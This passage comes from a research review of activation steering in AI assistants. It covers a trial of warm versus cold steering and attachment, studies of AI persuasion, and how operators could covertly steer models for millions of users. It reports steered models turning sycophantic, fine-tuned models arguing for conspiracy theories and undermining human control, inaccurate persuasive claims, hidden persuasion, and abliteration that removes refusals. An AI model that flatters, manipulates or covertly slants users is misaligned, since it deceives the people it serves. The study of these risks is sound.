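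It is unclear how far these comparisons apply to today's leading assistants. Most of the models tested had nine billion weights or fewer. The main exceptions were the larger models in the summarisation tests and Claude 3 Sonnet. In limited experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found that prompts and steering had comparable effects and side effects. None of these studies tested steering in a live service, and Anthropic concluded that operators would need to evaluate it carefully before deploying it. In the summarisation tests, strong steering reduced quality less in larger models, so results from small models may exaggerate the damage. But larger models also followed prompts better, which gives operators less reason to steer them.

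## Has steering an assistant been shown to change the people who use it?

Steering an assistant changed the people who used it in one randomised trial, run by Kirk and colleagues. People who talked for four weeks to an assistant steered to be warm became more attached to it than people whose assistant was steered to be cold. They were also more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, but their emotional and social health did not measurably differ. This appears to be the only published trial that randomly assigns people to differently steered assistants and measures how the people change.

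Such trials are rare partly because they cost far more than tests on a model alone. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about work at Britain's AI Security Institute, Gausen argues that they are still necessary because an answer's effect depends on who reads it, in what setting, and after how many similar answers. The institute has run dozens of studies of AI influence with over 80,000 participants, according to its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). The trial by Kirk and colleagues came from the same team.

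### Recognising an emotion in steered text

Some researchers have had people read steered text without measuring whether it changed them. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered an 8B Llama 3 model towards six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They made a difference-of-averages vector for each emotion and added it at every layer, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Each of 190 people read 48 of the resulting texts and rated, from 0 to 7, how strongly each emotion came across.

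Stronger steering made five of the six target emotions more noticeable. The average rating for fear rose from 0.85 without steering to 4.80 at the highest strength, and disgust rose by about as much. Joy rose only from 2.57 to 3.83, partly because the unsteered texts were already fairly cheerful, and surprise did not rise at all. The texts became harder to understand at strengths above about 0.15. People also saw more sadness in texts steered towards fear, an overlap that an automatic emotion classifier largely missed.

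Diallo and colleagues told the raters to judge the emotion in the text, not their own. A reader can recognise fear in a paragraph without feeling afraid, so the ratings only show that people notice this kind of steering. People can also be affected by changes they don't notice. Most participants in the experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues noticed no change, but average feelings towards the other party still shifted.

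### How Kirk and colleagues steered the assistant

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary how much an assistant behaves like a friend. Their range runs from what they call relationship-seeking assistants, which are warm, personal and human-like, to relationship-avoiding ones, which are impersonal and behave like tools.

They trained their steering vector instead of subtracting averages. Their data consisted of about 16,000 examples, each with a conversation, a warm reply and a cold reply. Let Δw be the change in the log-probability of the warm reply when the vector is added to the model's activations, and Δc the change for the cold reply. Training looks for the vector that gives the highest average value of

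log σ(β(Δw − Δc))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is 0.1. If a vector raises the log-probability of the warm reply by 4 and lowers that of the cold one by 6, Δw − Δc is 10 and σ is 0.73. For a vector that does nothing, σ is 0.5. About half the time, the procedure subtracts the vector and rewards the opposite change, so that one vector works in both directions.

Kirk and colleagues tried 32 such vectors in two sizes of Llama 3.1 and chose one for layer 31 of the 70B model. That model is much larger than those used in most steering research but far smaller than the leading assistants.

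Automated tests supported the researchers' two reasons for preferring steering to prompts: finer control and resistance to users' instructions. Each unit of steering strength raised the model's score for relationship-seeking by 2.39 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Equivalent steps in a written prompt raised it by 1.83 points for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. When simulated users asked the assistant to act like a close friend or more like a tool, the prompted models' scores changed by about four points, while the steered model's score changed by less than 0.25.

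That last test used strengths of 1.5 in either direction, whereas the trial went no higher than 1, so participants in the trial may have found it a little easier to change the assistant's manner. But in ordinary use, someone who asks a strongly steered assistant to stop acting like a friend may find that it continues.

Most of the model's abilities stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's at the strengths in the trial, but its sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% as the vector's strength increased from −1.5 to 1.5. The warm assistants were therefore probably also more flattering, and the trial can't show how much of their effect came from warmth rather than from agreeing with people. That distinction matters a lot to anyone hoping to build an assistant that is warm but honest, though it may not matter to an operator who wants users to come back.

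### What changed over a month

Kirk and colleagues recruited UK adults to match the census on age, gender and race. Of the 2,028 who entered the four-week trial, 1,996 had at least one session and 1,820 stayed to the end. Participants talked to their assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people joined a separate study with a single session and more questions about a month later.

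Each study randomly assigned participants a steering strength (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), a conversation topic (personal matters or UK policy), and an assistant that did or did not remember earlier conversations. In the four-week trial, about 400 people got each strength. The table shows the average for the two warm strengths minus the average for the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Warm minus cold |
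|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (separation distress) | +6.0 |
| Seeing the assistant as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Finding that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Believing that AI really is conscious and has feelings | +4.9 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Most participants still didn't believe that AI is conscious, and on average they still saw their assistant as more of a tool than a friend. Their sense of it as a friend formed within the first week and then stayed about the same.

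The experiment also randomly varied the assistant's memory and the topic of conversation. Giving the assistant a memory moved it only 3.0 points towards "friend", much less than steering did. Talking about personal matters instead of policy moved it 5.7 points, and raised the intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points, slightly more than steering did. So an operator who encouraged people to confide in an assistant might create as much demand for AI companionship as one who steered it to be warm.

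Averages don't show how a change is spread across people. An average increase of six points in separation distress could mean that everyone became slightly more distressed or, much more worryingly, that one person in ten became 60 points more distressed and the rest didn't change.

Steering had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health (depression, anxiety and wellbeing) and another for social health (loneliness and social connection). The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

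These intervals rule out a large average benefit or harm, but not a small one that would matter across many users. Suppose 10% of people score badly enough on emotional health to need help, and scores follow a bell curve. If everyone's score worsened by 0.05 standard deviations, the share would rise to about 10.9%, or about 9,000 more people per million.

People who discussed personal matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the personal group more likely missed a benefit than suffered a direct harm, because it did no worse than people who had only one session. But the one-session group came from a separate study, and people were not randomly assigned between the two studies. Those willing to sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from those who joined for one.

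All the figures so far are self-reported, and participants who have spent a month with a friendly assistant may say they'll miss it just to be polite. Kirk and colleagues therefore added a behavioral test. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered a choice between saying goodbye to the assistant and finishing at once. The pay was the same either way, so participants who said goodbye gave up time for no extra money.

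Of the participants, 44% said goodbye, and they reported more separation distress than the others (65.6 against 35.9). But people with warm assistants were not detectably more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones. The rate was highest at moderate warmth, but it was also raised at the coldest setting, where 16% of those who said goodbye felt worse about the assistant afterwards. Saying goodbye was the only measure of behaviour, and it is evidence that people who feel attached act on it, but only weak evidence that warmer steering makes more people act that way.

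Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the assistants could change people's moral views and charitable giving, but left those results for a separate paper.

### Moderate warmth had the largest effect

Kirk and colleagues plotted the outcomes against steering strength and fitted curves of the form

y = b₀ + b₁α + b₂α² + b₃α³

where y is an outcome such as separation distress and α is the strength. If only b₁ mattered, every step in strength would add the same amount. The squared and cubed terms allow the curve to bend.

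Attachment, seeing the assistant as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at a steering strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Participants also liked the warmest assistant less. It was not noticeably less coherent, so Kirk and colleagues suggest an effect like the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that nearly human robots can cause. An assistant that claims to have lived through a divorce may put people off in a way that one that merely sounds kind does not. The study tested no other strength between 0 and 1, so the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5.

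The risk is harder to spot because the assistant that affected its users most was not the one that behaved most strangely. It may also resemble assistants that people already use. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was rising by nearly one point a year on a scale from 1 to 10. Recent models scored about the same on average as Llama steered at a strength of 0.3. Their makers presumably reached that level through ordinary training, so a population can gradually come to use warmer assistants without anyone steering activations.

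### Fading appeal and lasting attachment

Participants enjoyed the warm assistants more at first, but this appeal faded over the month, while people with cold assistants came to like theirs more. The warm assistants also improved people's mood after a conversation slightly more than the cold ones did (by 2.5 points). This benefit shrank over the month too, but separation distress grew.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this with a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. A smoker may crave cigarettes more each year while enjoying them less. The study measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the assistant each day, and wanting by their separation distress each week. Sadness at an ending is a rather indirect measure of wanting, but the rise in people's intention to seek AI companionship also suggests that wanting increased.

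Companies usually train models on people's preferences in single conversations, when a warm assistant has its greatest advantage. Because that appeal fades, a company that picked a steering strength from a one-day test could easily choose one that its users would enjoy less a month later. The trial also suggests that people can come to like a more businesslike assistant if they use it for long enough, and an operator could produce one with a negative steering strength.

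### One more case for every 23 people

To see how many individuals showed the pattern, Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. They got four groups:

- 45.2% liked the assistant more and wanted it more.
- 18.1% liked it less and wanted it less.
- 13.8% liked it more but wanted it less.
- 23.0% liked it less but wanted it more, which Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency.

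They then calculated a number needed to harm, which epidemiologists use for the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected:

NNH = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

For every 23 people who used a warm assistant instead of a cold one, about one more showed the dependency pattern, or about 4.3 more per hundred. If the result carried over to a million users, about 43,000 more would show the pattern with warm assistants than with cold ones.

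Kirk and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.28, which implies that the share of people who showed the pattern rose from roughly 21% with a cold assistant to 25% with a warm one. Most people who showed it with a warm assistant would therefore probably have shown it with a cold one too. The difference was larger between warm assistants that discussed personal matters and cold ones that discussed policy, with a number needed to harm (NNH) of 11, or about 91,000 more people per million.

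The figure of 43,000 is imprecise. Its one-sided p-value of 0.025 corresponds to a 95% interval from about zero to about 87,000, and applying the figure to the outside world adds further uncertainty.

The classification is also rough because it depends on the direction of each change and not its size. Someone whose liking fell and separation distress rose by one point each counts as much as someone for whom both changed by 40 points. Liking also tended to fall for warm assistants and rise for cold ones, so the fall in liking could explain some of the extra cases without any additional increase in wanting.

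"Dependency" may be too strong a word. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that these bonds can be meaningful, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Kirk and colleagues note that severe dependency means continuing despite harm, whereas their participants showed no clear harm. They suggest that AI companionship might instead crowd out healthier activities. The published summary of Gausen's talk refers to "addictive relationships", which is a stronger claim than the trial makes.

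### Would a million real users react the same way?

An operator who starts steering an assistant would probably see a smaller effect on users than the trial's headline figures, mainly because those figures compare a warm assistant with one steered to be cold. The operator would normally begin with an unsteered assistant, which is somewhere in between.

The 43,000 extra cases are the difference between a million people with warm assistants and a million with deliberately cold ones. Switching on a vector in an ordinary assistant would probably add fewer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the average scores for some outcome, from the coldest strength to the warmest, are 30, 33, 38, 42 and 38. The two warm strengths average 40 and the two cold ones 31.5, a difference of 8.5. But raising the strength from 0 to 0.5 adds only 4 points, and raising it from 0 to 1 adds nothing. The real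 curves also peaked at 0.5.

Kirk and colleagues had a good reason for this choice, because participants could change the unsteered model's manner through what they said to it, and only the steered groups were sure to get the intended treatment. The contrast is well suited to showing that steering can affect people, but less suited to predicting the effects of a particular company's edit.

The participants' circumstances were also unusual. Kirk and colleagues paid them £12 an hour to talk to an assistant for a few minutes each weekday. Real users can leave when the appeal fades, which would reduce the effect, or talk for hours every night, which might increase it. People who choose a companion app probably differ from a cross-section of British adults, and the trial included no children. Kirk and colleagues mention reports of mental health crises among vulnerable users, but effects on such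 users could easily go unnoticed in an average over the general population.

It's also unclear how long the effects last. A single session had no detectable effect on people's beliefs about AI consciousness or their interest in AI companionship, which Kirk and colleagues take as evidence that repeated exposure is needed. But people in the single-session study answered the questions after a month without the assistant, while people in the four-week trial answered right after their last conversation. The difference could come from how recent the exposure was as well as how often it happened. A follow-up some months after the four-week trial would help separate the two.

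Other trials don't fill this gap. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, also ran a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a longer-term study of personalised models, but that study is about personalisation, not steering, and it used written instructions to set up the control group's assistant.

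The only evidence over a longer period is observational. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and this use may have made them lonelier. If so, four weeks could be too short to detect harm. But nobody assigned these people to use chatbots, so a bereavement or a move to a new city, for example, might have increased both their chatbot use and their loneliness.

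An operator worried about such effects could switch the steering vector off in seconds, but some users might be upset. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users grieved when an update changed their AI companion's personality.

### Effects on people who never used the assistant

Kirk and colleagues studied participants individually, so their trial could not detect how one person's assistant affected anyone else. If a participant with a warm assistant starts spending less time with a friend, the friend may become lonelier. The trial would not record this if the friend wasn't a participant. If the friend was in the cold group, their loneliness would count against the cold assistant and make the warm one look better than it is.

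Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) argue in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* that such effects could be important, because habits people form with language models "do not stay on-screen" but spread through their dealings with others. Someone used to an endlessly patient assistant might become less tolerant of impatient friends, or might learn to listen better and be kinder to them. Both are plausible, but the steering trial provides no evidence for either.

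Researchers could look for these effects by randomising whole groups, such as student residences or workplaces, and then questioning everyone in them, including people who never used the assistant. This would need many more participants, because members of a group resemble each other and so each provides less independent information than a stranger would. Beliefs about AI consciousness would be a good outcome to measure, because they shifted by about five points after a month and people talk about them, so one user's change of mind could influence people who never used a steered assistant.

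## Does steering make an assistant more persuasive?

Nobody appears to have published a trial that tests whether steering makes an assistant better at changing people's minds. In the closest test without human participants, steering didn't reliably make the model try to persuade more often. Large trials have measured how other changes to an assistant affect its persuasiveness, but not steering.

Discussions of AI persuasion often conflate persuasion attempts, persuasive effects, and slant. Suppose someone asks an assistant about a tax on sugary drinks. If the assistant argues for the tax, that is a persuasion attempt, whether or not the user agrees. If the argument raises the user's support for the tax, that increase is its persuasive effect. Support could also rise after an answer that doesn't argue for the tax but mentions more benefits than drawbacks. In that case, the answer's slant changed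 the user's view without a persuasion attempt. An edit could change one of these without changing the others, for example by making an assistant argue more often but less well.

### Does steering produce more attempts?

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, tested whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, would try to persuade people without being told to. They took a benchmark of 600 claims, ranging from plain facts to conspiracy theories and calls for violence, and removed its instruction to persuade. For each claim, a simulated user expresses doubt, the model replies, and another language model judges whether the reply tries to talk the user into the claim.

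The experiment used four vectors to steer the model. Three represented evil, sycophantic and hallucination-prone personas. The fourth came from 36 pairs of benchmark examples, each with one example that attempted persuasion and one that did not. This vector had the best chance of working, because its examples covered the same behaviour and topics as the test.

Chang and colleagues first steered at a single layer (15, 20 or 25) with a strength of 1.25. They then steered at every layer with a strength of 5, giving layer ℓ only the difference between its own vector and the previous layer's:

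v_ℓ − v_{ℓ−1}

An edit at one layer carries forward to later ones, so adding the full vector at every layer would count it many times over.

The steered models took on the personas but tried to persuade about as often as before. With single-layer steering, the hallucinating persona argued for conspiracy theories slightly more often (28% of claims instead of 24%), while attempts to persuade about opinions and controversial claims mostly fell slightly. Steering every layer led to slightly more attempts about facts and conspiracy theories but fewer about opinions. The vector built from persuasion examples increased attempts no more than the personas did.

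Fine-tuning the same model had much larger effects. Chang and colleagues trained one version on harmful replies in the "evil" persona and another on about 1,000 truthful arguments about harmless topics. The table shows how often each version argued for the claim.

| Kind of claim | Original model | "Evil" training | Harmless persuasion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 70% | 59% |
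| Undermining human control | 25% | 59% | 33% |
| Clearly harmful acts | 0% | 82% | 4% |

The rate at which the "evil" version argued for plain facts also fell, from 91% to 6%. The other version is more worrying for ordinary companies, because a developer who trains an assistant on honest sales arguments could end up with one that defends conspiracy theories.

### Method, model or strength?

The model's small size can't fully explain why steering failed, because fine-tuning changed the same model a lot. But the comparison favored fine-tuning, which could adjust the whole network using about a thousand arguments, while the persuasion vector came from 36 pairs. A fairer test would build both from the same examples.

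The steering strengths may also have been wrong. Chang and colleagues report one strength for each set-up, but Raj found that the usable strength varies between behaviours. The persona vectors were clearly strong enough to change the model's character, but there is no similar sign that the persuasion vector did anything.

The scoring could also have hidden an effect, because it counts only arguments for a claim. The simulated user always doubts the claim, so a sycophantic model should agree with the user and score lower. If steering made a model argue harder against conspiracy theories, the model would be scored as making no attempt to persuade. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the test may miss attempts of this kind by their fine-tuned models.

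Other vectors might work better. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a vector for analogies raised a Gemma model's analogy score from 2.74 to 3.53, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Analogies are a common tool of persuasion, so steering can change at least some of a model's rhetoric. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering can also cause the kind of broad misbehaviour that researchers had previously produced by fine-tuning. The Qwen results are therefore evidence against the few vectors and strengths tested, but only weak evidence about steering in general.

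### Reading persuasion from activations

A better persuasion vector might come from probes. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B as it processed conversations in which one speaker tried to persuade another. One probe predicted whether the attempt succeeded. Others predicted the listener's personality and whether the speaker appealed to logic, emotion or credibility. Each needed only about 100 synthetic training examples per category.

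Researchers tested the probes on dialogues between language models and on human conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. In the human conversations, the probe predicted donations best from the middle of the dialogue, where people tended to make up their minds. In the dialogues between models, it did best near the end.

These probes only read activations, and steering along their directions may not make an assistant more persuasive. The success probe's estimate fell sharply when one person refused to donate, but rose again when the conversation ended with "Have a nice day!" The probe seems to detect agreement and friendliness in the listener's words. Adding its direction to a model's activations might make the model write as if the user had already agreed, which is unlikely to persuade them.

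### Steering a negotiator's tone

In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B as it haggled over second-hand goods with another language model. To decide where to steer, they ran the model on well-judged and badly judged replies, swapped activations between the two runs, and found where a swap most changed which reply the model preferred. They then added a difference-of-averages vector there.

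Steering made the buyer more polite. Indirect requests rose from 24% with only a prompt to 37% with steering, and blunt ones fell from 30% to 19%. The average improvement in price rose from 0.40% to 0.52%, a difference of 36 cents on a $300 bicycle.

Chebrolu and colleagues also steered for empathy in text-message conversations, and three people rated the quality of 200 items from the dialogues. Single steered replies averaged 3.53 out of 5, against 2.20 for prompted ones, though each condition had at most 46 items. In longer dialogues, the share of positive replies rose from 33% with the prompt to about 78%, whether Chebrolu and colleagues steered both speakers or neither. This casts doubt on their argument that the effects of steering build up over a conversation. Despite the paper's title, no person negotiated with the model or reported a change of opinion.

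### What makes an assistant persuasive to people?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials on this question. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 models. The models were instructed to persuade them, and the conversations lasted about nine minutes. Across the conditions, opinions moved an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group.

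The table shows how much various changes added to that effect.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different training by OpenAI | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasiveness: Llama models | 2.3 |
| The same method: leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
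| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

Combining the most persuasive options gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. In the experiment with a follow-up, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Persuasive models made more factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims also became less accurate. When researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. But telling a Llama model to make facts up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

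Steering doesn't look like a promising way to make an assistant more persuasive. Bas and Novak found that steering changes a model's manner more easily than it supplies facts, and Adarsh and colleagues found that steered answers often gave less support for their claims. An operator who wants to change attitudes would probably do better with a prompt that asks for evidence than with steering.

### Successive stages of training

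A newer study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), found a larger benefit from fine-tuning. It randomly assigned 835 Americans to read neutral texts or texts by one of four models on ten political issues. Three of the models were successive versions of an 8B Llama 3.1 model, trained first on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments.

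Texts from the version trained on persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than texts from the conspiracy-trained version. The final stage added 0.03, which was not statistically significant. GPT-4 was given a persuasive prompt and information about each reader, but its texts changed attitudes no more than the neutral texts did.

The GPT-4 result is hard to reconcile with the larger trials, in which even a 200-word message from the later GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't preregister their study, and they measured attitudes only immediately after participants finished reading. Their fine-tuning result is still useful, but it needs replication.

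Their study also comes close to testing steering. The Llama model they started from had already undergone "abliteration", a permanent edit that removes a refusal direction from a model's weights so that it refuses fewer requests. But all three trained versions shared that edit, and no group read texts from the unedited Llama model, so the study can't show how the edit affected persuasion. The edited model still refused some requests to make a text more persuasive, so the researchers began with the conspiracy training.

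### Actions and everyday conversations

Changing what people think may require different methods from changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used models to encourage 14,779 UK adults to support real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Emphasising information about the issue was effective at changing attitudes but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

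The other strategies included appeals to emotion and gradually increasing requests. Steering might therefore increase an assistant's influence on people's actions more than on their attitudes, since it is better at changing tone than at adding facts. This is speculation, because none of the petition experiments used a steered model.

All these trials paid people to discuss a chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a more realistic case in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

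The hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069). One openly persuasive conversation, which another group had at the end, shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations. These estimates correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month.

The assistant rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It mentioned the policy in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the treated users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics about the economy. Brief mentions also had little effect, and people with more opportunities to see them were no more persuaded. Treated users found the assistant slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages.

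Velez and colleagues used a prompt, but a steering vector would also have few opportunities to persuade people about politics, because it can't make them ask about the subject even though it can change every answer. Tam's examples suggest that a vector that also slants answers about work, money or where to live would have many more opportunities.

### Slant without an attempt

Steering might be most likely to change opinions by slanting what an assistant says. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. These suggestions affected both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people who talked with a model that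 had a hidden liberal or conservative bias also moved towards the model's side, whatever their own party.

Even an assistant with no assigned view can shift opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), UK adults talked aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some of the 616 participants only recorded their own views, as a control. None of the model's instructions told it to persuade. On an 11-point scale, conversations with no assigned stance moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Telling the model to hold that position moved them 0.96 points, and telling it to hold the opposite one moved them 0.38 points the other way.

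A model can still try to persuade without being instructed to. GPT-4o introduced new evidence or talking points in 73% of the conversations with no assigned stance, and some of those might count as attempts under Chang and colleagues' test.

Frantzi and colleagues also found no link between sycophancy and opinion change, although sycophancy did make people feel that the model agreed with them. The model was sycophantic in at least 87% of conversations in every condition, so there were few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison. The result gives little reason to expect that a more flattering assistant, such as the warm one in Kirk and colleagues' trial, would change more minds.

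Researchers have shown that steering can slant a small model's answers and, in separate trials, that slanted answers can change people's opinions. Steering could still have little effect on people, because steered text can be less coherent or less well supported than the text in those trials.

### The missing experiment

To close this gap, researchers could randomly assign people to steered and unsteered versions of the same model, and instruct the model to persuade half the people in each group. Comparing the two versions under those instructions would show whether steering makes arguments more effective. The same comparison among the remaining people would show whether steering makes the model attempt persuasion without being told to, or shifts opinions through slant alone. Judges who didn't know which version wrote each answer could count the attempts to persuade in the transcripts.

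The experiment would need two more groups. One would use a model edited with a random vector of the same size, to check whether any effect came from the chosen direction. The other would use a model prompted to produce the same slant or manner. If the prompt worked equally well, steering would add little to what operators can already do.

Researchers would measure attitudes before the conversations, immediately afterwards and several weeks later. They should also give people a chance to act, such as by signing a petition, because in the petition trials, effects on attitudes didn't predict effects on actions.

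For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

n = 15.7(1 − r²) / d²

people, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations and r is the correlation between people's attitudes before and after. Attitudes are fairly stable over a short experiment, and Frantzi and colleagues found an r of 0.94 in their control group. With an r of 0.9, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 300 people per group. If only 40% of that difference remained weeks later, detecting it would take about 1,900. An effect as small as the one Velez and colleagues found would need about 2,600. These are minimums, since some people drop out and attitudes become harder to predict over time.

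An experiment could also tell one more group of participants that the assistant might be biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that warning people about a model's bias against their party made it 23% to 28% less persuasive, depending on the strength of the warning. An experiment that told everyone about the steering could therefore underestimate the effect of hidden steering.

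Even this design would not measure how opinions spread from users to other people. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulates a network in which 60% of people use a biased AI to communicate. The average opinion moves towards the AI's bias, especially when the population is almost evenly split and the AI favours the smaller side. The size of the shift depends on assumptions about how stubborn people are, so the simulation can't replace a trial that randomises whole communities.

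Researchers could run the individual experiment without an AI company's help. Kirk and colleagues have steered a 70B open model for a month of conversations with about 2,000 people, and Velez and colleagues built their own assistant and found over 3,000 people to use it. The results might not hold for the larger commercial models that most people use, and only the operators of those models can edit their activations.

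## What could an operator do with steering that the public would not see?

The operator of a large assistant could steer it for millions of people without visible signs in their conversations. There is no documented case of an operator doing this to change the public's opinions. The closest known case is a hidden restriction Anthropic placed on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which may have used steering. But operators can already influence people covertly through hidden instructions, training and ranking rules, so the added risk from steering may be small.

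### The argument for concern

The argument has six premises:

1. A few parties control the models that many people use.
2. An edit made while the model runs adds no text to the conversation and need not change the model's weights.
3. The edit can differ from user to user.
4. People can't easily tell a small shift in answers from ordinary variation.
5. Small shifts in answers change what some people believe, feel or do.
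6. Someone with access will want to use it and keep quiet about it.

If all six are true, a few people could change a population's views without its knowledge.

Control over models is concentrated. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* put ChatGPT's active users at 500 million in April 2025, all with the same default behaviour. People can choose an open model, but if they use it through a hosting company, that company controls it.

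An operator can also change an assistant's behaviour without changing its weights. Camargo (2026) points out in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that people talk to a whole system, which may include hidden instructions, retrieved documents and edits to activations as well as the model. Users sometimes get a model to reveal its hidden instructions, but a steering vector isn't text, so the model can't repeat it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a version for selected partners, but has extra safeguards that limit its help with cybersecurity and biology. Someone who inspected only the weights would miss that difference.

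Varying an edit between users is technically easy, and SPREE already calculates a different steering strength for each user of a recommender. Camargo says an assistant could push harder on people it estimates to be receptive, but doesn't claim that any assistant does. If an operator did this, a journalist testing the assistant from a new account might not see what the targeted users see.

Simple arithmetic shows why a small shift is hard to notice. Let P(w) be the probability that the model writes word w next. Camargo considers operators who replace it with

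P′(w) ∝ P(w) exp(λs(w))

where s(w) is a score for how much the operator favours the word, λ is the strength, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose an assistant names a certain laptop brand 30% of the time. With a score of 1 for that brand, 0 for everything else and a λ of 0.23, the share rises to about 35%. Someone who asked ten times would see the brand 3.5 times on average instead of 3. But if a million people each asked once, 50,000 more of them would get that brand. Steering at the last layer works in nearly the same way, because the model calculates each word's score from that layer's activation.

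Steered answers need not contain anything false. In Camargo's example, an assistant asked about regulation could stress either consumer protection or the cost of compliance. Both answers are defensible, and steering could make one more common without ruling out the other. Outright censorship is easier to spot because some answers never appear.

Users do notice some small shifts, however, as they did in Velez and colleagues' trial of hidden persuasion. Steering can also make answers vaguer or less consistent, though users might mistake this for ordinary errors.

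The last two premises are mostly inferred. Kirk and colleagues showed that steering can change how attached people feel to an assistant, but nobody has shown that it changes political opinions. And someone who could gain from hidden steering may still not use it.

### Who could control the edit?

Developers have the most control because they hold the weights, run the servers and can measure how millions of users respond. They could steer a model for commercial reasons, such as to keep people engaged or to charge companies for favourable mentions. Camargo calls a paid mention "probability placement" when it is disguised as an ordinary recommendation. A developer might also hide an edit for safety reasons, because people who know about a safeguard can look for ways around it.

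Insiders could steer a model without their company's approval, out of political conviction, loyalty to an employer or a grudge. In 2025, xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, twice blamed Grok's political statements on unauthorised changes to its instructions. We should treat such explanations with some caution, since a company has an obvious interest in blaming one employee. Steering would require access to the code that runs the model, which a company can guard more closely than a text file of instructions.

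A company that hosts an open model can edit it without having trained it. UC San Diego describes work in which researchers steered 512 concepts, including fears, moods and locations, in some of the largest open models. One of the researchers, Mikhail Belkin, called the mathematics "surprisingly simple". A host might steer a model to favour an advertiser or a political cause. Suspicious customers who downloaded the same model from its developer would find nothing wrong with the weights, because the edits would be only in the host's version.

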